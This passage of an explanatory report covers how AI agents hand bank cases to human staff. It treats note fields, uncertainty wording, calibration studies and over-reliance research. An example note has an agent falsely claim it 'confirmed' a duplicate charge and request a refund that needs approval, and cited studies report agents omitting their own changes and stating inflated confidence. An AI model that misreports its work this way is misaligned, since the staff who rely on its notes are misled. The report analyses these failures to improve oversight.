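Medicine is moving towards similar rules. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that summaries name their source documents and dates, and separate documented facts from interpretation. For AI agents, *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a system that ties each claim to a specific part of the tool record, so readers can go straight to the evidence.

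The evidence should come from a system other than the agent. If the only record of the freeze is the agent's own entry, "card frozen", the source just repeats the claim. Good records matter even more for the two facts about things that have not happened, since a missing entry may mean that nobody called the hotel or that nobody logged the call. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) therefore says that an operator who calls a log complete should test it against a record that the agent does not write. The bank could compare the agent's call log with the phone system's.

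A link to a source can still mislead. If the note links "One charge is a duplicate" to the statement, a receiver who follows the link finds two equal charges from the same hotel and may take them as proof. The label has to show that the agent inferred the duplicate without seeing the reference numbers.

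## Writing the handoff note field by field

Once the bank has a record of the case with a source for each fact, the agent has to turn it into a note. The receiver will read the note while a customer waits, so the order of the facts matters as well as their accuracy. The agent could write either of the following notes from the same record. Note A is a fluent paragraph:

> This customer's statement shows two charges of £640 from the same hotel, and I have confirmed that one is a duplicate. They are travelling tomorrow and have no other card, so please refund £640 as soon as you can.

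Note B has nine fixed fields, in the order in which the receiver needs them. The last column compares Note A line by line.

| Field | Note B | Words | Note A on the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | By 6 p.m. today, unfreeze the card or arrange another way to pay. The customer says they travel tomorrow and have no other card. Then decide on the £640 refund. | 30 | Includes the trip and the lack of another card, but only as reasons for a quick refund |
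| Blockers | Do not refund until the fraud team approves. Refunds above £500 need its approval, which nobody has requested. You may request it now. | 23 | Missing, and the note requests the forbidden action |
| Done so far | I froze the card as a precaution. You can lift the freeze. I have issued no refund. | 17 | Missing |
| Established | The card statement shows two charges of £640 from the same hotel. | 12 | Same fact, same source |
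| Inferred | One charge is probably a duplicate (60%), but two separate bookings would look the same. | 15 | "I have confirmed", which is false |
| Tried without success | I looked for the hotel's reference numbers, which would settle it. The statement does not show them. | 17 | Missing |
| Not checked | Nobody has contacted the hotel. | 5 | Missing, and "confirmed" suggests that somebody has checked |
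| If things change | If the hotel reports two bookings, no refund is due. If the customer postpones the trip, the 6 p.m. deadline moves too. | 22 | Missing |
| Evidence | Links: statement, card status, refund rules, full chat | 7 | Missing |

Note A conveys two of the six facts, the charges and the customer's travel situation, while Note B conveys all six. Without the labels, Note A has 47 words and Note B has 148. At four words a second, they take about 12 and 37 seconds to read, so the template adds about 25 seconds of reading for this receiver.

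### What each field is for

The *decision needed* keeps the receiver from working on the wrong problem. This customer asked for a refund, which can wait, but a frozen card will leave them unable to pay from tomorrow. The field takes about eight seconds to read, more than any other, but it shows the receiver why the rest matters. In an example from *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a company's chatbot asks the personnel department whether adoptive parents get the same leave as other parents. Its message includes three possible answers, a deadline, and the answer it will assume if nobody replies. The bank could add a similar default to its own notes, such as keeping the card frozen if nobody acts by 6 p.m.

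The *blockers* field keeps the receiver from mistaking a requirement for a comment. It opens with the prohibition so that a receiver who reads no further still knows not to pay. The rest of the line states the condition, who can meet it, and what the receiver may do in the meantime. This takes about six seconds. If there are no blockers, the agent can write "None".

*Done so far* covers what the agent has changed and whether the receiver can undo it. Agents often describe this poorly. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and then broke something in the software environment, for example by making the files read-only. An agent that couldn't continue could file a ticket asking a person for help. A language model then rated 3,149 tickets on whether a recipient could act on them. More than 99% fully described the obstacle, the help needed,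 and the condition for resuming work. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, meaning what it had changed, what remained to do, and whether it had tested its changes. Nearly all the tickets that the model rated less than sufficient had this gap.

At the bank, leaving out the agent's own action makes a true sentence misleading. A receiver who reads in Note A that the customer has no *other* card, but doesn't know about the freeze, will assume that this one works. Including the field prevents that mistake and adds about four seconds of reading.

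The *established* field gives the receiver facts they can use without checking them again, and the source shows how far to trust each one. Naming the card statement as a source adds only a few words. In the first line of Note B, "the customer says" identifies the source of the information about the trip.

The *inferred* field keeps a guess from passing as a fact. "I have confirmed" in Note A is an overclaim because the agent never checked. Note B gives the agent's estimate and the other explanation that fits the evidence. Including that explanation takes only eight words and tells the receiver what to ask the hotel. Whether to express the doubt as "probably", 60% or both is a separate choice.

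The *Tried without success* field saves the receiver from repeating attempts that have already failed. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through a task and had another model take over. Without notes, the second model needed 13% to 29% more steps if the first agent had already failed a test and begun a correction than if it had only made its first edit. The tasks with failed tests may also have been harder, but someone who sees only the current files can't tell what has already failed. At the bank, reading this field takes four seconds, which is probably less time than the receiver would otherwise spend searching the statement for reference numbers.

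*Not checked* takes the least time of any field, about one second, and covers what a retelling of events is most likely to omit. If the note doesn't mention a check, the reader can't tell whether the agent made it. If the bank's software keeps a list of open requirements, it can draft this field from that list.

The *If things change* field protects the receiver from an outdated note by pairing a possible event with a response, as the contingency plans in I-PASS do. It takes nearly six seconds and is the most speculative field, since an agent can always imagine more possibilities. Two contingencies is a sensible limit, and a case that somebody will pick up immediately may need only one.

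The *evidence* links take two seconds to read unless the receiver opens one. Every short note leaves out detail, and the links help the receiver recover it. KC and Budathoki found notes that preserved the general story but dropped the exact command or warning the next agent needed. A link to the message where the customer mentions the trip is more useful than a link to the full chat.

### What current designs pass on

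Handoff notes have no standard format, so each company chooses what to send. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, calls escalation to a human a pattern rather than a settled protocol.

Contact-centre products mostly transfer the conversation and whatever the builder adds to it. According to Microsoft, an agent built with Copilot Studio can pass data to an employee's screen, including variables stored during the chat. If two topics in the chat use the same variable name, only the latest value gets through. If the bank's customer also asked about a £12 fee, and both topics stored an "amount", the employee would see £12 instead of £640.

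Twilio's *AI to human handoff* describes a set-up in which employees can read an AI-written summary before they accept a case and while they work on it. Reading it beforehand lets them see what they are taking responsibility for. The set-up requires turning on a beta feature.

Guides for builders recommend more structure. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* treats a handoff as a data contract, so the sender knows what to include and the receiver knows what to expect. It recommends versioning the format so that receivers can reject malformed packages. That works well between programs, but a bank shouldn't reject an escalation over an empty field while the customer waits. It could send the case on and mark the field as missing.

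*Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a second program that watches an agent for signs of trouble, such as repeating the same action. When the program detects one, it passes the case to a person and explains which sign it detected and what the agent was trying to do. The prototype made only three handoffs, one of which succeeded, so it is a design example rather than evidence that passing on this information works.

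The table compares these designs with the nine fields. The last column lists what each design has no built-in field for, though builders can often add their own.

| Design | What the receiver gets | No set place for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Copilot Studio) | Customer's phrases, agent's message, language, identifiers, stored variables | Blockers, doubts, missing checks |
| Twilio | Conversation context, AI-written summary, optional extra data | Blockers, doubts, missing checks |
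| AWS | Task description, completed work, stored memory, reason for the handoff | Deadline, blockers, missing checks |
| CHAP | Task summaries, status, next action, blockers, policy constraints | Difference between evidence and inference |
| Chen and colleagues | Obstacle, evidence, attempted fixes, reason for needing help, help requested, condition for resuming | The agent's own changes and tests |
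| KC and Budathoki | Changed files, latest test and result, work done, failures, uncertainty, how to undo changes, next action | Deadline, missing approvals |
| Xu | Full chat, original request, partial results, state of the task, reason for stopping | Deadline, blockers, how to undo actions |

CHAP deliberately leaves each builder to decide whether to label claims as evidence, inference or assumption, and it doesn't define what a confidence score means. A bank that adopted CHAP would still have to design the fields that distinguish Note B from Note A.

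These documents show what companies can send. They contain no measurements of whether people make better decisions with one package than with another.

### Fixed fields or free text

KC and Budathoki compared the two formats. They stopped a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and had three models each continue from the same files under four conditions: no notes, a free-text summary, fixed fields, and the full log of the first agent's work. The table shows the median number of logged steps (actions and their results) and the share of tasks solved.

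| Receiving model | No notes | Free text | Fixed fields | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 steps, 46.4% | 53 steps, 51.4% | 55 steps, 50.8% | 41 steps, 52.5% |
| Gemma | 49 steps, 42.5% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 39 steps, 43.6% | 21 steps, 49.2% |
| Devstral | 175 steps, 34.3% | 123 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% | 73 steps, 49.2% |

Free-text and fixed-field notes both saved a lot of work. Neither was clearly better, with solved rates differing by at most 1.2 percentage points. The improvement in solved tasks over having no notes was statistically significant only for Devstral. An employee who has read fifty notes in the same layout may find the blocker faster than in a paragraph, but this experiment can't show that because the receivers were language models, which don't skim.

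In one task, only the model given a note with fixed fields succeeded, because the note identified the bug, the relevant test and what was still doubtful about the first agent's repair. In another, the model given fixed fields failed because its note left the test result unclear, while the models given a free-text note or the full log succeeded.

The better argument for fixed fields is that software can check them and fill in some of them without the language model. It can detect an empty field more easily than information missing from a paragraph. In KC and Budathoki's format, a program filled seven of the fourteen fields, including the latest test and its result, from the logs and saved files, and a model wrote the rest. At the bank, software could fill in "Done so far" from the card system, so the freeze would appear even if the agent left it out.

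Fixed fields also have a weakness, because agents may fill them in fully and neglect everything else. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents almost always fully described the obstacle, the requested help and the condition for resuming, which had fields on the ticket. Most of the gaps were in what they reported about their own changes and tests, which had no dedicated field. The researchers recommend adding prompts for saved changes, unfinished work and the state of testing.

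A completed field can also be wrong. The judge in that experiment saw the task and the ticket but not the agent's trajectory, so a detailed false statement could have earned full marks. An agent that must fill in "Not checked" on every case may learn to write "Nothing" by rote. The bank can catch some of these entries by comparing them with its records. If the note has "Nothing" under "Not checked" but the phone system shows no call to the hotel, the software should flag the note.

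The unusual fact is harder to handle because none of the nine fields covers it directly, and an agent working through the form could leave it out. Suppose the customer mentions that somebody claiming to be from the hotel phoned yesterday and asked for the card number again. This may be a sign of fraud, so the receiver should hesitate before lifting the freeze.

CHAP gives an example of what free text can add. A support manager going off shift warns the next one about a draft reply that quotes an outdated shipping policy, and adds that the same error came up three times during the shift and that the engineers know about it. A form with one entry per case has no obvious place to record that an error keeps recurring across cases.

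The bank can add a free-text line to the template, labeled "Anything else that could change the decision". The line should be optional, because the AI agent would soon fill a required one with pleasantries. If the line is filled in, it should appear directly below the blockers.

### One summary or several layers

The full log gave the best results for all three models, but it was too long for an employee to use. With the log, the model's starting text had a median length of about 87,000 characters, compared with 7,200 without notes. A person reading four words a second would need nearly an hour to read the extra text. With either kind of note, the starting text was about 10,000 characters long.

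Presenting the note in layers lets each receiver choose how much to read. The first three fields of Note B could appear on the employee's screen when the case arrives and the other six after they accept it, with the full record available through the links. The 500-character summary in the AWS call-centre example would have room for the first three fields (about 380 characters) but not the whole note (about 800).

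Busy employees may read only the top layer, so it should contain every fact that could stop them from doing harm that they can't easily undo. In this case, the doubt about the duplicate can stay in the second layer because the missing approval already stops the refund. If the charges were £64 each, no approval would be necessary, and the 60% estimate would have to move to the top. The agent or the software has to choose what goes in the top layer for each case, because a fixed rule such as "show the first three fields" would hide the most important doubt in the £64 case.

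### Whether to recommend an action

A recommendation saves the receiver from working out the next step alone. It can also *anchor* them, meaning they start from the agent's suggestion and adjust too little when the evidence points elsewhere. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that people may rubber-stamp a recommendation that an agent frames confidently.

The choice depends on how much time the recommendation saves and how many errors it causes. Suppose again that an employee's time costs £8 per case and a wrong action costs £200. A recommendation that saves a quarter of the employee's time saves £2 per case, which exceeds the cost of the errors only if it causes fewer than one extra wrong action per hundred cases. The савings probably exceed that cost in simple cases where mistakes are cheap, but a bank would have to measure the effect on its own staff.

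The agent can plainly recommend low-risk steps, such as requesting the fraud team's approval or calling the hotel. At worst the receiver loses a few minutes, and they may learn something that settles the case. The agent should be more careful with steps that are hard to reverse or that depend on its own inference. The refund recommended in Note A meets both conditions.

For those decisions, the agent can list the options without choosing one. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need help from people, describes an agent that has a software fix but finds two files it might apply to. The agent sends an engineer a short summary with two buttons, one for each file. This is quick to answer and doesn't push the engineer towards either file. But a list of options can anchor people too, because neither button lets the engineer reject the fix. Note B has the same weakness. It offers two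 choices, to unfreeze the card or arrange another way to pay, and a receiver might not think of asking the customer to delay the trip. A third option, "something else", would at least remind the receiver that the list may be incomplete.

If the agent recommends something, the note should present it as the agent's suggestion, along with the main reason against it: "I suggest refunding one charge once the fraud team approves, but I have not ruled out two bookings." A general warning is probably not enough. KC and Budathoki told the receiving models to treat the notes as history rather than truth and to verify important claims, but some still trusted a mistaken interpretation and continued with the wrong approach.

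## Stating uncertainty so that the receiver can act on it

When an agent suggests refunding one charge but warns, "I have not ruled out two bookings", the receiver learns that the agent has a doubt. To act on it, the receiver also needs to know how serious the doubt is and how to resolve it.

### Four kinds of doubt

The bank case contains four kinds of doubt, and each calls for a different response.

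| Doubt about | At the bank | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The customer says they have no other card, but the bank can't see cards from other banks. | Ask the customer |
| An inference | One charge is probably a duplicate, but two bookings would look the same. | Compare the hotel's reference numbers |
| The search | The agent found no reference numbers, but it looked only at the statement. | Search the bank's other systems or call the hotel |
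| The future | The fraud team may not reply before the customer leaves. | Arrange another way to pay |

A single confidence score for the whole case hides these differences. Suppose the agent estimates a 95% chance that the customer has no other card, a 60% chance that one charge is a duplicate, a 70% chance that the bank holds no reference numbers, and a 50% chance that the fraud team replies in time. The average is about 69%. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 20%. The agent could report either number as its confidence, but the receiver could not tell from either one that they should call the hotel.

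Two uncertainty scores can be more useful than one. An online shopping agent may be unsure because many shirts look alike or because the customer never gave a size. It should choose carefully in the first case and ask the customer in the second. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, told agents to report separately how confident they were in their next action and how unclear the request was. The agent asked for clarification if the second score passed a threshold.

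Matsnev tested this on tasks, half of which lacked important details. The performance measure, like the one in HiL-Bench, penalised both missed and needless questions. In simulated household tasks, agents that reported two scores did 73% better on this measure, on average across five models, than agents that reported one. The second score also triggered the question automatically, so splitting the score may not explain the whole gain.

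### How medical students signal doubt

People who hand over a case rarely attach confidence scores to their statements, but their wording still reveals some of their doubts. Gärtner, Prediger and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers*, recorded 87 final-year students in Germany. Each student saw three patients, played by actors, and handed them over to another student. In the 261 handovers, the researchers counted 1,879 expressions that weakened a statement and 1,505 that strengthened one, a combined average of about 13 per patient.

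The researchers took their categories from *Implicit expression of uncertainty* by Gärtner, Berberat and colleagues (2020). The categories of weakening expressions roughly match the four kinds of doubt at the bank.

| Category | Share of weakening expressions | Examples | Closest kind of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | 55.4% | "maybe", "probably" | An inference |
| Incomplete | 27.2% | "unclear", "not yet" | The search |
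| Alterable | 9.3% | "at the moment", "for now" | The future |
| Unreliable | 8.1% | "she said" | A fact |

A listener can easily miss these signals. "She is stable at the moment" may be a warning that the patient could get worse, or just a turn of phrase. Listeners who notice the signal may also disagree about its strength. Gärtner, Prediger and colleagues cite research in which radiologists and primary care doctors differed on how much doubt the phrases in radiology reports expressed.

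The counts cover only indirect wording, so they don't show how often the students said outright that they were unsure. Harendza, Bacher and colleagues (2023) write in *Implicit expression of uncertainty in medical students* that doctors often avoid saying so because others may take it for incompetence. Across 6,358 passages from the same handovers, students strengthened their statements more often than they weakened them when reporting what they had done or found, but weakened them more often when concluding what should happen next. The receiver of such a handover therefore has the least clear guidance on the part that requires action. One student, for example, said that the team should do a heart scan "at some point later".

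### A score that answers one question

The *Patient Acuity Rating* turns one of these judgements into a number. The doctor who knows the patient rates how likely the patient is to deteriorate, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

Phillips, Yuen and colleagues (2012), in *Supplementing Cross-Cover Communication with the Patient Acuity Rating*, tested how much this number adds to a written handoff. They gave 48 interns real handoff notes for ten patients and asked how they would respond to a hypothetical problem during their shift. The interns then saw the rating from the patient's own team and answered again. Across 480 scenarios, they changed:

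- how concerned they were in 47.9% of cases
- how important they thought it was to see the patient immediately in 48.7%
- how confident they were in their own assessment in 43.2%

The notes had evidently not conveyed all of the team's judgement. New interns changed their answers more often than experienced ones, so the rating may help most when the receiver has little experience. However, the percentages only measure how often interns changed their answers, and the new answers weren't necessarily better.

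Some evidence suggests that the rating contains useful information. *Predicting and Communicating Risk of Clinical Deterioration* (Ratelle, Kelm and colleagues, 2014) studied 78 residents on hospital wards. Patients whom third-year residents rated 6 or 7 had about 18 times the odds of deteriorating in the next 24 hours. But senders and receivers agreed only moderately about the risk, scoring 0.51 among first-year residents and 0.42 among third-year residents on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Senders could often tell which patients were in danger, but ordinary handoffs did not reliably convey this to receivers.

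The Patient Acuity Rating is also a single score, but it avoids the problem with the agent's 69% because it measures only one thing. A bank could likewise ask its agent how likely the customer is to be unable to pay tomorrow. The receiver could use the answer to decide how urgent the case is, if the agent's estimates are reliable.

### Whether an agent's confidence matches its results

An agent is well *calibrated* if about 60% of the statements it makes with 60% confidence are true. Two studies compared agents' stated confidence with the results the agents achieved.

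In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model inspected each finished repair and estimated the chance that it was correct. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models research difficult questions on the web and state their confidence at every step.

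| Task | Average stated confidence | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Programming, Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Research, five models, halfway through | 77% | 31% |
| Research, five models, at the end | 65% | 31% |

In every row, the stated confidence is more than twice the success rate. Newer models have since replaced the three used in the programming test and may do better, but a bank should not assume they do.

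Overconfident scores can still be useful if the agent gives lower scores to the cases it gets wrong. Li and colleagues measured this by picking one successful and one failed attempt at random and checking how often the successful one had the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. The average was 85% at the end of the task but no more than 60% halfway through. The researchers attribute the difference to agents abandoning one line of search for another, so an early score may refer to an approach the agent later drops. In programming tasks, where early steps limit what the agent can do later, the halfway figure was between 66% and 78%.

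An agent that escalates, like the bank's, also stops partway through a task, so its confidence may be closer to the halfway results than to the final ones.

Low scores were more trustworthy than high ones. When the research agents finished with a confidence below 80%, they had failed 95% of the time on average. But only 46% of the failures came with a score that low. The receiver should therefore take a low score seriously without treating a high one as proof of success. Similarly, the coding agents' final reports were more reliable when they admitted failure than when they claimed success.

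### Improving the estimate

A bank can correct overconfident scores with its own records. If the agent is right only 35% of the time when it states 75% confidence, the software can display 35% instead. Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical correction of this kind cut GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 42 percentage points to 1.

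Correcting the scores does not make them better at separating good repairs from bad ones. GPT-5.2 Codex's original scores ranked a correct repair above a faulty one only 58% of the time, so the corrected scores would stay close to 35% for most repairs. They would be accurate on average but would hardly help anyone decide which repairs to check.

Asking the agent to look for problems can add information. In one task, a programmer needed a library website to return an extra field. The ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of being correct, but the change failed. A reviewer told to find bugs had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out.

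This instruction reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for faulty repairs than for correct ones, although the difference could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it fell about equally for both, so the statistical correction could have achieved the same result without the search for bugs. The search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. At the bank, the equivalent would be to ask the agent, before it writes the note, how both charges could be valid.

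Other methods don't rely on the agent's first answer. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a separate program that estimates the chance of success from the whole trajectory. Training can also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding accurate confidence reduced calibration error from 42 percentage points to below 12.

The customer's tone may affect the agent's wording too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. A bank should therefore test its agent on cases with worried customers, such as one who is about to travel without a working card.

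### What readers believe

A good estimate helps only if the reader understands it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge whether a model's answers were right, using only its explanations. They compared these judgements with the model's internal probability for each answer, which participants could not see.

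The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants did so only 59% to 60% of the time, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The internal probabilities could have warned them, but the models' explanations did not convey that information. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old, but the finding about human readers may still hold.

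The researchers then varied the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording, as it should. But it also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the hedge. At the bank, three sentences about the matching amounts and the matching hotel could make the duplicate seem more certain without adding any evidence.

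When the researchers looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers judged the answers more accurately. The readers did not answer more questions correctly themselves, because they usually didn't know enough to improve on an answer they doubted. The receiver at the bank, however, can check a doubtful answer by calling the hotel.

The phrasing of a hedge also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. The impersonal "There is uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

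Villavicencio and colleagues tested how detailed an AI system's uncertainty information should be. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or a colour behind each word showing the model's uncertainty about it.

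None of the displays significantly improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty (73% compared with 67%). People who saw a score for each step checked less. They opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and made fewer web searches. The researchers suggest that the detailed scores let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere.

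This result suggests a risk in listing doubts one by one in a handoff note, because the receiver may treat the list as a substitute for checking. The comparison is limited, though, because each group saw a different kind of display as well as a different level of detail, and the scores came from a model that was often overconfident. The displays also showed how doubtful each step was, but not which check would resolve the doubt.

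### Words, numbers, ranges and checks

Suppose the bank's agent writes, "This could possibly be a duplicate charge." The receiver can't tell how likely that is or what to do about it. The agent could rewrite the sentence in three ways:

1. *In words:* "One charge is probably a duplicate, but I have not seen the hotel's reference numbers."
2. *As a number:* "There is a 60% chance that one charge is a duplicate. The other possibility is two separate bookings."
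3. *As a check:* "I can't tell a duplicate from two bookings. Ask the hotel whether both charges have the same booking reference."

Words are quick to read, but two employees may take "probably" to mean different things. The bank could define a few terms, such as "probably" for 55% to 80%, and have the agent use only those. Defining the terms makes their meaning consistent but doesn't make the agent's estimates more accurate.

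A probability such as 60% lets the receiver compare cases and weigh the consequences of a mistake, but it looks precise even if the agent made it up. The bank should therefore show numbers only for types of judgement where it has compared the agent's estimates with what turned out to be true.

A range works well for quantities. If the fraud team usually replies within two to six hours, a receiver who sends the request at 1 p.m. knows the answer may come after the 6 p.m. deadline. A range works less well for a yes-or-no question. "Between 40% and 80% likely to be a duplicate" shows the estimate is rough, but a receiver with a customer waiting may not know what to do with it.

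Naming a check gives the receiver something to do, and the agent can name the right one even when it is badly calibrated. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of a duplicate at 95% can still correctly report that the booking references would settle the question. The experiments by Steyvers and Villavicencio and their colleagues varied hedges and scores but did not test statements that name a check, so the case for them rests on argument. When a doubt can't be checked, such as whether the fraud team will reply in time, the note should give a fallback.

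For most inferences, the agent can combine the first and third versions: "One charge is probably a duplicate. The hotel's booking references would settle it." The bank can add the number once it has tested the agent's estimates.

### Which doubts to include

If every note contains six hedges, receivers may learn to skip them, including the one that matters. The results for coloured words partly support this objection, since people who saw uncertainty marked throughout the answer agreed with the AI more often. But each person answered only eight questions, so the experiment can't show what employees do after reading hundreds of notes.

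The agent can limit the problem by listing a doubt only if it could change a decision. To test this, it can ask whether anyone would act differently if the doubtful statement were false. Doubt about whether the customer has another card belongs in the note, because having one would make the frozen card less urgent. The agent can leave out doubt about whether the customer booked the hotel by phone or online if the answer would affect neither the refund nor the card.

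Someone other than the receiver may make the decision. The fraud team will need to know about the doubt over the duplicate when it decides whether to approve the refund, and it may see only what the receiver forwards.

The agent can also misjudge which doubts matter. An employee might know that this hotel takes phone bookings by hand and often enters them twice, which would make the discarded detail important. The software should keep omitted doubts in the case record, where the receiver can open them through the evidence links. The bank can review a sample of closed cases for omitted doubts that would have changed the outcome, and adjust the agent's instructions if it finds any.

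## Preventing over-reliance on the note

Even a careful note will sometimes be wrong, and the receiver may be the last person who can notice before somebody acts on it. *Over-reliance* means accepting an incorrect AI output when checking it would have shown the error. For example, an employee over-relies on the note if they read "One charge is a duplicate" and ask the fraud team to approve the refund without calling the hotel, when there were actually two bookings.

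### Why a good note can make checking worse

An employee without a note has to open the statement, read the chat and work out what happened. This is slow, but it gives them a chance to notice that the statement has no reference numbers. A note saves them the search but also removes that chance. Accurate notes make the problem worse, because someone who has read fifty of them has little reason to open the records for the next one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test of medical AI, likewise warns that high accuracy can raise the risk that doctors accept the remaining errors.

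The receiver also takes their starting question from the note. Note A, the fluent paragraph requesting a quick refund, presents the case as a payment to make. An employee who accepts this may check the amount carefully without ever checking whether the card works.

Errors are also hard to spot from the wording. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a doctor reported a summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record had "moderate", and either word reads normally in a sentence. A colleague who is guessing may hesitate, but a language model can write a guess as fluently as a fact. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this fluency makes people accept more errors, but found no study that tested this directly.

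Omissions should be harder still to catch. A receiver who doubts "three charges of £640" can count the charges, but if the note leaves out that nobody has called the hotel, nothing in it prompts the receiver to check. Language models do have this weakness. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested how well three older models could correct answer keys, some with wrong answers added and others with right answers removed. The models caught 71% to 86% of the additions but only 10% to 38% of the omissions. The model that reached 38% did so by suggesting many answers that didn't belong.

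The evidence on people is more limited and doesn't show the same gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted false statements. Physicians may know from training what a complete text should contain. A bank employee who knows the £500 rule could likewise notice a missing approval, but may not be in the habit of asking whether anyone has phoned the merchant.

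### How often professionals accept wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how much flawed AI advice harmed physicians' diagnoses. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

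Physicians given error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed suggestions. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy in those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

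Professionals also pass on flawed text. Biro and colleagues gave primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The medical reference service epocrates adds that they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 75% of the participants considered the AI drafts safe.

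In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their error rate fell from 29.2% to 17.4%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Only 3% of the 736 decisions got worse. But the physician started out right and the AI was wrong in just 48 of them, and in 17 of those 48 (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. A low rate of harm can therefore result from the AI seldom being wrong, even if people often miss its errors.

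Two trials had reassuring results, but neither result shows how often people accept wrong advice. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy dropped with AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepared cases for specialists, which is closer to a handoff. Those specialists' notes were no different from those of colleagues without the chatbot, so the researchers found no sign of copying.

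Experience reduces over-reliance but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
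|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suggestions from a real product might be wrong less often, and radiologists might treat them differently. Still, even the most experienced group lost more than a third of its accuracy. A bank should expect new employees to need the most protection, but senior employees may need it too.

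### Summaries that claim more than their sources

A note can also mislead by stating something true too broadly. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that turned a result about the people studied into a general statement, changed a finding from past to present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. One study had found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but a model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

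DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of summaries, depending on the model and the prompt. For 100 medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with summaries by human experts. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they contained broad conclusions.

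The measure is strict, because a general statement in the present tense can be justified. All ten models are also now old. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up on how people and models read such statements, suggests that models may broaden conclusions because they interpret unqualified sentences more broadly than the scientists intended.

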